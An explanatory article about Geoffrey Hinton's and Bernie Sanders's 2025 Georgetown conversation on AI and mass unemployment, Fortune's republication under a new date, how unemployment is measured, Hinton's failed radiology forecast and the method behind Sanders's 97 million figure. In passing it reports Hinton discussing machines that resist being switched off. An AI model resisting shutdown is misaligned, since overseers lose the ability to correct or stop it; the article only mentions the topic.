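# Geoffrey Hinton and Bernie Sanders on mass unemployment from AI

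## The conversation at Georgetown and its return as news in August 2026

On 18 November 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the US senator Bernie Sanders talked about artificial intelligence for about an hour on stage at Georgetown University in Washington. Hinton said that many people think AI will very likely cause massive unemployment, and that technology companies are betting on AI to replace workers. Fortune magazine built a story around these two remarks in December 2025. It later republished the story on its website under a new date, 16 August 2026, and other outlets reported the remarks within a day.

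The remarks are part of a wider debate about displacement, the loss of paid work when machines take over people's tasks. Machines have displaced workers many times before, and most of those workers eventually found other work. Hinton doubts that this will hold for AI, while many economists expect that it will. Some technology executives expect a future in which hardly anyone needs a job, and regard that as good news. Hinton warned of mass unemployment, in which the share of people who seek work and find none rises far above the level of a normal recession, but he gave no figure or date.

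### Hinton, Sanders and the evening in Gaston Hall

Hinton is a British computer scientist and a former professor at the University of Toronto. For decades he studied artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. Progress was slow until 2012, when his student Alex Krizhevsky built a network that could identify what a picture showed. Google soon bought Hinton's start-up, according to Combs in *Bernie Sanders and 'godfather of AI' warn about unemployment*, a report for the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield, and journalists call him the "godfather of AI". He left Google in 2023. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, gives the usual explanation, that he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. But according to Ma (2026), in *‘Godfather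 of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*, Hinton told the Financial Times that he left because he was 75 and no longer programmed as well as he once had, and he thought that since he was leaving anyway, he could talk about the risks.

Sanders, an independent who represents Vermont, ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020 and has made inequality the main subject of his career. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs over the next decade. He has also called for the government to break up OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He objects to the technology's owners more than to the technology itself, and told the Georgetown audience that the struggle is over "who controls it and who benefits from it".

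Georgetown's Institute of Politics and Public Service hosted Hinton and Sanders in Gaston Hall, a campus auditorium, for "AI: The Promise and the Peril". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders had announced the event on 14 November in *Sanders and ‘Godfather of AI’ to Discuss the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which said that it would be live-streamed and that only members of the university could ask questions. Higgins (2025), in *What I Learned From Bernie Sanders and Geoffrey Hinton’s Conversation on AI*, a student's account, describes a line that wound through Healy Hall, which houses the auditorium, and outside. Sanders asked Hinton questions, occasionally adding context, and students asked theirs afterwards.

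Besides jobs, Hinton and Sanders discussed chatbots as companions, wars between robot armies and the use of AI in universities, according to *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025), an article in the student magazine The Georgetown Voice. Hinton spoke at length about whether people could still switch off machines smarter than themselves. At the end of the evening, Sanders asked for a show of hands. Many students saw AI as a positive force in their own lives, and almost all of them were worried about its impact.

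*AI: The Promise and the Peril*, a recap by the event's host, the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service, dates the event to "Tuesday, November 19th". That must be a mistake, because 19 November 2025 was a Wednesday. The senator's announcement, both student publications and a page from Georgetown University's computer science department all give the date as Tuesday the 18th. The National's report, online by the early morning of the 19th, also describes the conversation as having already taken place.

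### What Hinton said

Hinton told Sanders, "It seems very likely to a large number of people that we will get ..." The quotation comes from Fore's *‘Godfather of AI’ says Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right* (2025), published in Fortune on 4 December. Taken literally, the sentence reports what many people believe, but the second half of Fortune's headline presented it as Hinton's own forecast, with the words "but he predicts mass unemployment is on its way".

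The headline misrepresented Hinton's sentence, but probably not his views. At another point in the evening, he said that if AI becomes as smart as people, those who lose their jobs to it will have no other jobs to go to. Two months before Georgetown, he had gone further and made a flat prediction to the Financial Times, in an interview that Ma summarizes for Fortune: "It's going to create massive unemployment and a huge rise in profits."

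But in that same interview he said that people who claim to know what will happen "are just being silly", and at Georgetown he told Sanders that he could see only a year or two ahead. *Can AI and Society As We Know It Coexist?* (2025), a post on the conservative American site Hot Air, says that Hinton seemed to be trying hard to avoid predictions altogether. The fairest reading is that Hinton does expect mass unemployment, though with a good deal of doubt, and that on this occasion he presented it as other people's opinion.

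The first half of Fortune's headline has less support. Fore wrote that Hinton considers the predictions of Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang likely, including Musk's belief that most people will not have to work at all in less than 20 years. But Fore quotes nothing from Hinton about Gates, Musk or Huang, so the claim that Hinton thinks "Bill Gates and Elon Musk are right" is Fore's paraphrase. It is a strong claim to attribute to Hinton, who told the same audience that he had no idea what would happen in ten years.

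In his other famous remark, Hinton asked where the companies would find "the roughly trillion dollars they're investing in data centers and chips", and answered that much of it would have to come from selling AI that does people's work for less. The Hoya and Fortune printed slightly different versions of his answer.

| Part of the remark | The Hoya | Fore, in Fortune |
|---|---|---|
| Other income | "you can get subscription fees, but" | left out, with dots in its place |
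| The product | "AI that will do the work and work much cheaper" | "AI that will do the work of workers much cheaper" |
| The bet | "these guys are really betting on AI replacing people" | "these guys are really betting on AI replacing a lot of workers" |

The Hoya's second line looks like a mishearing, since "the work of workers" and "the work and work" sound alike and only the first makes good sense. An article of 26 November, which TRANSCEND Media Service reposted as *Godfather of AI Predicts Total Breakdown of Society* (2025), supports Fortune's version of the third line. It also has "a lot of workers", and it came out eight days before Fore's story. "A lot of workers" is a slightly more limited claim than "people".

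The Hoya is the more useful of the two on the first line because it includes Hinton's words about subscription fees. They show that he allowed for another source of income and called the replacement of workers "one of the main sources", a weaker claim than saying that the investment can pay off in no other way. Anyone who needs the exact words can check the full recording that the institute posted beneath its recap. Hot Air's transcription covers other passages, on the pace of progress and on machines that resist being switched off, and Hot Air copied the "very likely" sentence from Fortune.

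### From the student papers to Fortune

The first reports covered the evening as a campus event with many subjects. Combs, in The National, put unemployment and the lack of regulation in the headline and quoted Hinton on why AI differs from earlier disruptions of work. The Hoya opened with the speakers' call for caution and regulation. The Georgetown Voice and Higgins followed on 21 November, and Higgins highlighted Hinton's view that "massive unemployment" sets AI apart from past technologies. In *The extraordinary opportunities and dangers that AI and robotics pose*, Sanders quoted Hinton's line about people having no other jobs to go to, to support his own October report.

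Fortune's story of 4 December changed what the event was known for. Fore put the two remarks one after the other near the top, below the predictions of Gates, Musk and Huang, and later writers mostly worked from that arrangement. Some made Hinton's claims stronger. In *Godfather of AI warns of job losses due to AI adoption*, written for the Pakistani broadcaster ARY News, Shah (2025) reports Hinton as saying that big technology companies invest with one clear goal, to replace human workers with cheaper systems. At Georgetown, Hinton had described this as one main source of revenue among others. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Says Future Jobs Won’t Come Close* turned Fore's paraphrase into a statement by Hinton that the executives' predictions, including Huang's, were likely.

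The "very likely" sentence lost its qualification in the same way. Tech.co's undated *Godfather of AI* has the headline "Mass Unemployment 'Very Likely' Due to AI" directly above the full quotation, which includes the words "to a large number of people". On 8 December Fortune's Chinese edition published a translation, Fore (2025), titled *人工智能教父预言:大规模失业即将到来*. The translator kept the qualification in the body, where mass unemployment is very likely "in many people's view", but the headline means "Godfather of AI prophesies: mass unemployment is about to arrive".

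### The same story with a new date

Fore (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*, which Fortune dated 16 August 2026, is nearly the same text as the earlier version. The headline no longer names Gates and refers instead to "billionaires like Elon Musk". Inside the article, the "recent discussion" with Sanders became a "November 2025 discussion", the date of Hinton's Nobel Prize changed from "last year" to 2024, and the bank HSBC's estimate of OpenAI's finances now has a month of publication. A closing note says that a version of the story first appeared on 4 December 2025. Readers of the whole article therefore learn when the conversation took place, but those who see only the headline and the date above the text will take it for news from August.

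The revision left one time reference unchanged. In both versions, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia warns that unemployment among recent college graduates could reach 25% "in the next two to three years". That period ends between December 2027 and December 2028 if counted from the first publication, and eight months later if counted from the second, although Warner had said nothing new.

Fortune had handled an earlier Hinton story the same way. Ma's article about the Financial Times interview is now dated 12 January 2026, and a note at the end gives the original date as 6 September 2025. Here too, some outdated wording remained. Ma cites a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York "at the time", but then adds that layoffs "are expected to rise in the coming months", meaning the last months of 2025. Fortune also has the January text at a second web address that contains no date. Between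 September 2025 and August 2026, Fortune's readers could find four differently dated stories, based on two interviews, in which Hinton warns of massive unemployment.

Other outlets took up the August version within a day, and less carefully:

- On 17 August the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published Al Bayan's *«عراب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يحذر* (2026), in Arabic. The article credits Fortune but calls the remarks "new warnings", and it leaves out Sanders, Georgetown and the date. In it Hinton regards waves of mass unemployment as inevitable, which is further than he went on stage. It also describes comments on his warnings from the Guardian, the Washington Post and Nikkei Asia, without giving a title or date for any of them.
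- The Serbian financial site Kamatica published Kamatica's *Kum veštačke inteligencije upozorava* the same afternoon. Its readers learn that Hinton was speaking with Sanders at Georgetown, but not when. The wording is milder than Al Bayan's (AI "could" lead to mass unemployment), and Warner's two to three years are there again, now running from August 2026.
- In Britain, International Business Times UK's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Tech Firms Are Selling AI* (2026) also came out on 17 August. Neither the headline nor the summary dates the remarks. The summary does place the risk of massive unemployment "in the coming decade", a deadline that Hinton had not set at Georgetown.

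Of these August publications, only Fortune's own plainly gives the date as November 2025. A separate letter about AI that Sanders sent in August 2026 may have added to the confusion.

The correction matters because Hinton spoke before any employment figures for 2026 existed, so those figures can be used to test what he said. A reader who believes he spoke in August 2026 might reasonably assume he was responding to half a year of such figures.

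### What counts as unemployment

The test also depends on what the unemployment rate measures, which is narrower than everyday speech suggests. Each month US government interviewers question about 60,000 households on behalf of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A person who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week counts as employed. A person counts as unemployed only if he or she had no work, was available for it, and had looked for it at some point in the previous four weeks. (People on temporary layoff who expect their employer to call them back count as unemployed even if they have not been looking.) The employed and the unemployed together make up the labor force, and the rate is a simple fraction:

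unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

Students, retired people, stay-at-home parents and people who have given up looking for work are outside the labor force, so they are not counted in either the numerator or the denominator of the unemployment rate.

US unemployment peaked at 7.8% after the recession of the early 1990s and at 6.3% after the recession of 2001. The worse downturns of the early 1980s and of 2008 and 2009 raised it to 10.8% and 10.0%. In April 2020, when the pandemic shut much of the economy, it jumped to 14.8%, but most of the unemployed were on temporary layoff, and the rate was back below 7% by October. The worst year on record is 1933, at about 25%, a figure reconstructed later because the monthly survey began only in 1940. Unemployment in Spain and Greece passed 25% in 2013 and stayed above 20% for years.

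Against this background, mass unemployment would have to mean a rate that stays well above 10%. Duration matters because unemployment can spike while most of the jobs still exist, as it did in the spring of 2020, when the rate was the highest since the 1930s.

Job losses do not always raise the unemployment rate, and arguments about AI often go wrong on this point. In a hypothetical labor force of 100 people, 95 work and 5 are looking for work, so unemployment is 5%. AI then displaces ten of the workers.

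| What the ten do next | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten look for work and find none | 85 | 15 | 15.0% |
| Five keep looking, five give up | 85 | 10 | 10.5% |
| All ten give up looking | 85 | 5 | 5.6% |
| All ten find new jobs at lower pay | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |

Ten people lost their jobs in every row. In the third row, none of them has work again, yet the unemployment rate has hardly changed. In the last row, the rate has not changed at all, although ten households are poorer.

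Statisticians have other measures for these cases. The share of all adults who have a job falls by the same amount in each of the first three rows. Economists often prefer the share among people aged 25 to 54, because few of them are studying or retired. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also publishes a broader unemployment rate, which includes people who want a job but have recently stopped searching, and part-time workers who want full-time hours. In late 2009 the broader rate was about 17%, while the ordinary one was 10%. None of these measures captures a move from a well-paid job to a badly paid one. Tracking that requires data on wages and on the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits.

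The figures quoted alongside Hinton's remarks should be read with the same care. Sanders's figure of nearly 100 million, which according to Fore rests partly on estimates generated by ChatGPT, counts jobs that could disappear over ten years. It doesn't imply a particular unemployment rate, because it doesn't measure how many of the people in those jobs would find other work in the meantime. The US labor force has about 170 million people, so unemployment would approach 60%, more than double the 1933 level, only if everyone in those jobs were out of work and searching at the same time. Warner's 25% is an unemployment rate, but only for recent college graduates, a small part of the labor force. Their rate could reach 25% while the national rate stayed within the range of an ordinary recession.

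## Hinton's argument that lost jobs will not be replaced

Hinton agrees that earlier technologies created new jobs for the people they displaced. He expects AI to be different because once it matches human intelligence, he said of displaced workers, "any job they might do can be done by AI". Higgins wrote down the remark at Georgetown.

### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

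1. AI becomes at least as capable as people.
2. AI can then do any job that a displaced worker might move to.
3. Employers choose the cheaper option, and AI is cheaper.
4. No law or policy stops them.

If all four premises hold, people who lose their jobs will not find other work, however many new kinds of work appear. The second premise separates Hinton's argument from older fears about machines. A power loom could weave but could not keep accounts or drive a tram, so displaced weavers and their children could take those jobs. An AI as capable as a person could do a new job as soon as it appeared.

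Hinton's first premise is about future AI systems. In June 2025 he told Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast The Diary of a CEO, that he guessed superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work, was 10 to 20 years away. He also said it might be 50 years away, according to the transcript published by The Singju Post.

The second premise does not quite follow from the first, because a lot of work takes more than intelligence. A machine that knows everything a plumber knows still cannot fit a pipe without hands. Hinton accepts this, and told Bartlett that AI would need a long time to match people at physical manipulation and that "a good bet would be to be a plumber". Until robots catch up, the argument covers only mental work.

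The third premise partly describes the present, since companies already buy AI where it saves them money. But a system that can do a job may still cost more than the person who does it now, and wages can fall in response. Economists therefore disagree about whether paid work would disappear if AI could do everything.

The fourth premise, which is about politics, is true of most office jobs today but not of medicine, where rules often require a doctor to be involved.

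Hinton blames the harm he expects on the economic system behind the last two premises. In the Financial Times interview of September 2025, according to Ma, he said that "rich people are going to use AI to replace workers". He expected a few people to become much richer and most people poorer, and added: "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system." Three months earlier, he had given Bartlett a reason, saying that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits". That overstates the law, which leaves directors considerable discretion, but a company whose rivals cut their costs with AI will face much the same pressure.

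If Hinton is right about the cause, a government could prevent some of the harm by changing the rules. He told Bartlett that if a society shared things fairly, a big rise in productivity should make everybody better off. Sharing out the profits would deal with the poverty, but the displaced workers would still have no jobs, and that harm needs a different remedy.

### Fewer people for the same letters

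Hinton also makes a nearer-term claim about routine office work that does not depend on AI becoming as capable as people. He compares such work to digging ditches, which stopped being a job for strong people once machines could do it better. He told Bartlett that AI will "just" replace everybody in "mundane intellectual labor", then softened this by saying that one person with an AI assistant might do what ten people did before.

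Hinton's example is his niece, who answers letters of complaint to a health service. She used to spend 25 minutes reading each letter, thinking about a reply and writing it. Now she spends five minutes scanning the letter into a chatbot, checking the draft and sometimes asking for a revision. She can answer five times as many letters, so the service needs a fifth as many people to answer them. He expects the same for call center staff and for paralegals, who he said will not "be needed for very long".

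The claim holds if AI makes the work faster and the amount of work stays about the same. Chatbots could already speed up the work in 2025, but it is less certain that the amount of work will stay the same. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview with the Big Technology podcast, the interviewer put to Hinton an objection from people who build AI for customer service. When AI takes the simple requests, such as password resets, the human staff have longer conversations about the difficult ones, and these can be worth more to the company. In that case, some of the saved time goes into better service. Hinton himself thought AI would replace all of the call center workers who handle complaints about bills and the like, because they are badly paid and poorly trained and often do not know the right answer.

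Even if Hinton is right about the letters and the calls, displacement leads to mass unemployment only if the displaced workers can't find other jobs. Hinton suggests they won't when he asks, if AI can do all routine intellectual work, "then what new jobs is it going to create?" He told Bartlett that someone would have to be very skilled to have a job that AI could not just do. But he has also said that manual work is safe for a long time, and a former paralegal can look for manual work, though it may well pay less. The loss of these office jobs is therefore a better argument for falling pay among office workers than for mass unemployment, unless AI displaces them faster than other employers can take them on.

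### Why health care is different

Hinton makes an exception for work with elastic demand, meaning that people would want much more of it if it became cheaper. He told Bartlett that if AI made doctors five times as efficient, everyone could have five times as much health care for the same price, and that "there's almost no limit to how much healthcare people can absorb."

A calculation shows what the exception requires. An office that answers complaints and a clinic that sees patients each have 50 staff, who each have 400 minutes a day for cases. A case takes 25 minutes, so the office and the clinic each handle 800 cases a day. AI then cuts the time per case to five minutes.

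staff needed = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ 400

| After AI cuts the time per case | Cases per day | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints office, same number of letters | 800 | 10 |
| Clinic, demand doubles | 1,600 | 20 |
| Clinic, demand grows fivefold | 4,000 | 50 |
| Clinic, demand grows sixfold | 4,800 | 60 |

To save the jobs, demand has to grow at least as fast as productivity. If each patient takes a fifth of the staff time, a clinic that sees twice as many patients still loses 30 of its 50 staff. If the price also falls to a fifth, demand must grow more than fivefold for employment to rise, which economists describe as a price elasticity of demand greater than one.

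Hinton's phrase "for the same price" describes the third row of the table, where patients or their insurers spend the same amount as before, patients get five times as much care, and the number of doctors stays the same. Real demand may not grow that much, because patients have limited time for appointments, and where the state or an insurer pays, someone sets a budget.

Ma wrote that Hinton considers health care the one safe industry, which is broader than what Hinton told Bartlett. Hinton was talking about kinds of work and used health care as an example, and his niece answers complaint letters for a health service. Patients will not complain five times as often just because replies come faster, so a hospital's clerks could lose their jobs while its doctors keep theirs.

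There is also no obvious reason why demand should be elastic only for health care. People might want far more software, legal advice or private tuition at a fifth of the price. Hinton said that most jobs are not like health care but gave no evidence, and his argument that lost jobs will not be replaced depends heavily on that claim.

### Driving in fog

At Georgetown, in a passage that Fore quotes, Hinton compared predicting the future of AI to driving in fog, where the driver sees clearly for 100 yards but sees nothing at 200. He said that "we can see clearly for a year or two" but that nobody has any idea what will happen in ten years.

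Fog is a good analogy because it hides things abruptly. Each yard of fog blocks the same fraction of the light that reaches it, so if a tenth of the light gets through 100 yards, only a hundredth gets through 200. Uncertainty about a fast-growing technology builds up in a similar way. Suppose some measure of AI's abilities either doubles or triples every year, and nobody knows which. After two years it would be either 4 or 9 times today's level, but after ten years it would be either about 1,000 or about 59,000 times.

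This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified prediction of massive unemployment that Hinton had given the Financial Times two months before. Other parts of his position fit the comparison well enough. His claim about what happens "if AI gets as smart as people" is conditional, so someone can believe it without knowing when, or whether, AI will get that smart. His claim about routine office work is mostly about systems that exist or soon will. The same was true of his forecast, reported at the end of 2025 in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get* (Ma, 2025), that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" in 2026.

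Hinton's forecast of mass unemployment fits badly with his own view that nobody can see more than a year or two ahead. It depends on how soon AI reaches human ability and how many new jobs appear in the meantime, and both lie well beyond that range. According to Fore, Hinton expects AI to create some new jobs, but far fewer than it eliminates. He can still hold this as his best guess, since people often have to act on guesses, but "It's going to create massive unemployment" was too strong. Anyone who is sure that AI will create enough new jobs is also overconfident.

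### The radiology forecast

Hinton has made a forecast about jobs with a deadline before, and he was wrong. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts his remarks at a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. He compared a radiologist to the cartoon coyote who has already run over the edge of the cliff but "hasn't yet looked down". Hinton told Big Technology that he had not thought of it as a public statement and that it was "just a lecture at a hospital". He is probably misremembering, because the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for start-ups at the University of Toronto, filmed the remarks at its own conference.

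新浪网's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026) dates Hinton's remarks about radiologists to November 2016, so even the longer deadline has now passed. Before it did, a participant in the online forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* worked out that the forecast implied AI should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, except where the law requires a doctor.

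That has not happened. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer of the University of Virginia told Quiroz-Gutierrez, who also collected these figures:

- Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the medical website Medscape.
- The job board Radboard listed about 4,333 open positions in March 2026, and employers took 130 days on average to fill one.
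- Case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, according to the Journal of the American College of Radiology.

In November 2026, O'Donnell and Jones added in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area was short of 600 imaging technologists. These technologists operate the scanners, so the shortage reflects how many scans hospitals want and has little to do with how well AI reads them.

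AI explains only part of the growth in demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that AI tools have made imaging cheaper and faster, but Americans have also grown older, and more of them have health insurance. The tools have also fallen far short of the fivefold gain that the chatbot brought to the niece's letters. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, went on to co-found a company whose software drafts the conclusions of radiology reports. The software saves a radiologist close to an hour per shift.

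Besides reading scans, radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures. The public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that left the reading entirely to AI would lose that income, however good the AI was.

Hinton has twice corrected his prediction about radiologists. In 2025 he told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the speed. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, he now described AI as making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy". In June 2026 he told Big Technology that he had overlooked the elastic demand for health care, so he had not foreseen that cheaper readings would lead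 to more scans. He also said that he had known too little about the job, and had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but he told the interviewer that he had been "way early". As evidence, he mentioned about a hundred federally approved AI systems for interpreting scans. That figure is somewhat low, since the Food and Drug Administration's public list already had several hundred AI devices for radiology in 2025, though not all of them interpret scans. More capable systems are also being developed. In September 2026, 新浪网 reported that Alibaba researchers had published a general-purpose medical imaging system in *Science*. When asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than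 today, Hinton said he did not know for sure.

Critics have used the episode against Hinton. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited it to argue that AI automates tasks and leaves a job's purpose to people. According to Ifeng's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), Huang said Hinton had predicted that AI would completely replace radiologists within five years. That version omits Hinton's ten-year margin and turns a claim about reading scans into one about the whole profession. The same month, the summary of Bolt (2026), *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do to*, an article on the conservative site Townhall, said Hinton had admitted that his "AI job predictions were wrong", although he has admitted this about only one of them.

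Hinton's error about radiology is a good reason to distrust his timing. He was completely confident and knew more about the technology than almost anyone, but he misjudged its effect on radiologists because he did not know what they did all day. He could be making the same mistake about paralegals or call center workers. His exception for health care, based on its elasticity, is reasonable, but he raised it only after the forecast had begun to look wrong, so radiology cannot count as a successful test of it.

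The radiology case is much less relevant to the argument Hinton made at Georgetown, which starts from AI that can do everything a displaced worker could do. No such AI has worked in a radiology department. The fourth premise also failed there, because the payment rules protect the doctor's role. Herpfer finds the case reassuring but makes the same reservation. He expects most jobs to be reasonably safe in the medium run as long as AI does not make the leap to general intelligence, and says that a job will not go away "until AI is fully able to do the entirety of all the tasks". Hinton could agree with that statement, and the two differ mainly over how likely AI is to reach that point and how soon.

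### What Hinton said about jobs in late 2026

Hinton gave several interviews in the autumn of 2026, and the coverage was mostly about other dangers. He talked most about work in his interview with Nayeema Raza on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions on 6 October. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a summary on a Chinese business and technology site, lists the tasks that AI will automate first: those with clear inputs and outputs that people do entirely on a computer, such as junior programming, data analysis and gathering material. The summary mixes Hinton's views with its writer's commentary, so the emphasis may not be his. But the list fits what he told Bartlett in 2025, and adds programming and data analysis to the letters and legal work.

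According to the same summary, Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with OpenAI's GPT, which designed the experiments, ran the code and reported the results within minutes. This would once have taken him about a week. Hinton still had to choose the question and judge what the results meant. He can now try out many more of his old ideas, which makes research look more like health care than like answering complaints.

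El País published its interview with Hinton, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026), on 21 October. It opens with his regrets about his life's work, and the headline quotes him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. In June 2025 he had told Bartlett 10 to 20%, which he called a gut estimate. The change shows how loosely he holds such numbers. He has never given one for unemployment, so nobody can tell whether his estimate of that has changed too.

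The Guardian followed on 3 November, according to *“AI教父”最新警告* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina. The next day, TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing* quoted Hinton's warnings of "a huge gap between rich and poor" and "society being torn apart". On 20 November, Channel 4 News published an interview with Hinton, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026), which opens with his fear that companies are creating "alien beings" that could threaten mankind.

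Hinton does not seem to have changed his mind about jobs. He was already distinguishing between elastic and inelastic work in June 2025, and a year later he still said of call center workers, "They're out of work." He has become more careful about radiologists, and by the autumn reports quoted him more on inequality than on unemployment. A huge gap between rich and poor is the easier prediction to defend, because it could develop even if everyone who lost a job to AI found another at lower pay.

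## Sanders's argument about ownership, and the two men's joint warnings in 2026

Sanders's argument begins with the inequality that Hinton expects AI to deepen, and it works even if AI never matches human intelligence. A few very rich people own the technology, decide what it is for, and invest in it to become richer. Their business customers buy AI partly because it saves on wages. Neither group has a financial reason to protect the workers who lose out, so Sanders expects the owners to keep the gains unless voters and unions force them to share.

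### Why he expects the owners to keep the gains

In *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, an October op-ed for Fox News, Sanders (2025) asked why Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robotics. He asked whether they wanted to help the 60% of Americans who live paycheck to paycheck, and answered, "Maybe. But I doubt it." He thought they wanted more wealth and power.

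Bad motives alone do not show that workers will lose. Nineteenth-century mill owners did not install machines for their workers' benefit either, but wages eventually rose because employers competed for workers, goods became cheaper, and unions and new laws strengthened the workers' position. Sanders answers that American workers have since lost much of that bargaining power. His evidence is in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report that his minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee released on the same day as the op-ed. Since 1973, they wrote, output per hour has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average worker's real wages have fallen by nearly $30 a week. Union membership fell from more than 34% of workers in 1945 to 9% in 2024.

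The wage figure exaggerates the problem. It leaves out managers and benefits such as health insurance, and it starts from 1973, when wages were close to a peak. It also measures weekly pay, which falls when people work shorter hours. Broader measures show that pay has risen since then, though more slowly than productivity. Even so, if owners and top earners took most of the gains from earlier technology, Sanders can reasonably ask why AI would be different.

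His staff also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who studied four decades of changes in American wages. They attributed 50 to 70% of those changes to pay falling behind among groups of workers who did routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. Most of those workers still had jobs, so Sanders could be right about AI and inequality even if mass unemployment never comes.

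### Executives as witnesses

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Senate speech of 25 February in the Congressional Record, Sanders (2026) asked who was pushing the AI revolution, who would benefit and who would get hurt. To describe the effect on workers, he quoted "the owners and the leaders of this revolution in their own words". He read out predictions by Musk, Bill Gates, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would do most or all of the work people do now. He also quoted OpenAI's charter, in which the company says it wants to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

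Sanders quotes the people who build the technology, which makes it hard to accuse him of inventing the threat. He asked whether they were exaggerating and answered "Perhaps", but he still wanted senators to listen carefully.

Executives' statements are good evidence of their aims. The staff report gives examples of smaller companies that openly sell AI as a way to employ fewer people. The start-up Artisan told employers to "stop hiring humans", and Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, listed "no workers compensation" as an advantage of going driverless.

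But the same executives are much less reliable about what AI will do, because they raise money on its promise. When Sanders read the Senate a prediction that AI will replace all workers, he treated it as an admission, though such a prediction is partly an advertisement.

He was also careless when he told the Senate that Bezos planned to replace at least 600,000 Amazon workers with robots. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 on internal documents about 600,000 people whom Amazon would not need to hire by 2033 as its sales grew. Avoiding those hires would still mean fewer jobs, but it is different from replacing existing workers.

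### Where the figure of nearly 100 million came from

The exact figure in the staff report is 97 million, about three in five American jobs. To get it, Sanders's staff took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database called O\*NET. They asked GPT-4.1, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, whether within ten years AI or other machines could do each task fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all.

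The staff combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

The example in the table is a made-up hotel desk clerk. The staff did not publish the values they gave to the ratings, so the table uses assumed values of 1 for full automation, 0.5 for partial automation and 0 for none.

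| Task | Weight | Rating | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take bookings (core) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Process payments (core) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Answer guests' questions (core) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Help guests who are ill or locked out (core) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Send reminders (supplemental) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tidy the lobby (supplemental) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 |

The score is 6 out of 10, or 60%. If 100,000 people had this job and the score converted directly into job losses, the estimate would be 60,000.

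The mistake is to infer job losses directly from the tasks that can be automated. A small hotel with one night clerk still needs that clerk, because somebody has to let in a guest who is locked out. A large hotel with ten clerks might manage with four, but only if the automated tasks took up 60% of their time, and the method doesn't measure how long each task takes. Even then, if lower costs brought in two and a half times as many guests, all ten clerks would still be busy. Hinton made the same mistake when he generalized from reading scans to all of radiology, and Sanders's staff made it for 774 occupations.

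The ratings are also weak evidence. GPT-4.1 learned from human-written text, including much speculation about automation, and had no special information about what machines would be able to do in 2035. The staff did not describe checking its ratings with people who do the work or testing the method on a past decade. They still reported the losses as exact numbers of jobs, including 3,310,372 among fast food and counter workers.

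Sanders's staff built on *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which estimated how many tasks language models could speed up considerably. The paper called this exposure and did not predict how many jobs would disappear, but the staff treated exposure as job loss. They did the same with a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. The Senate report called this the "worldwide loss" of 300 million jobs.

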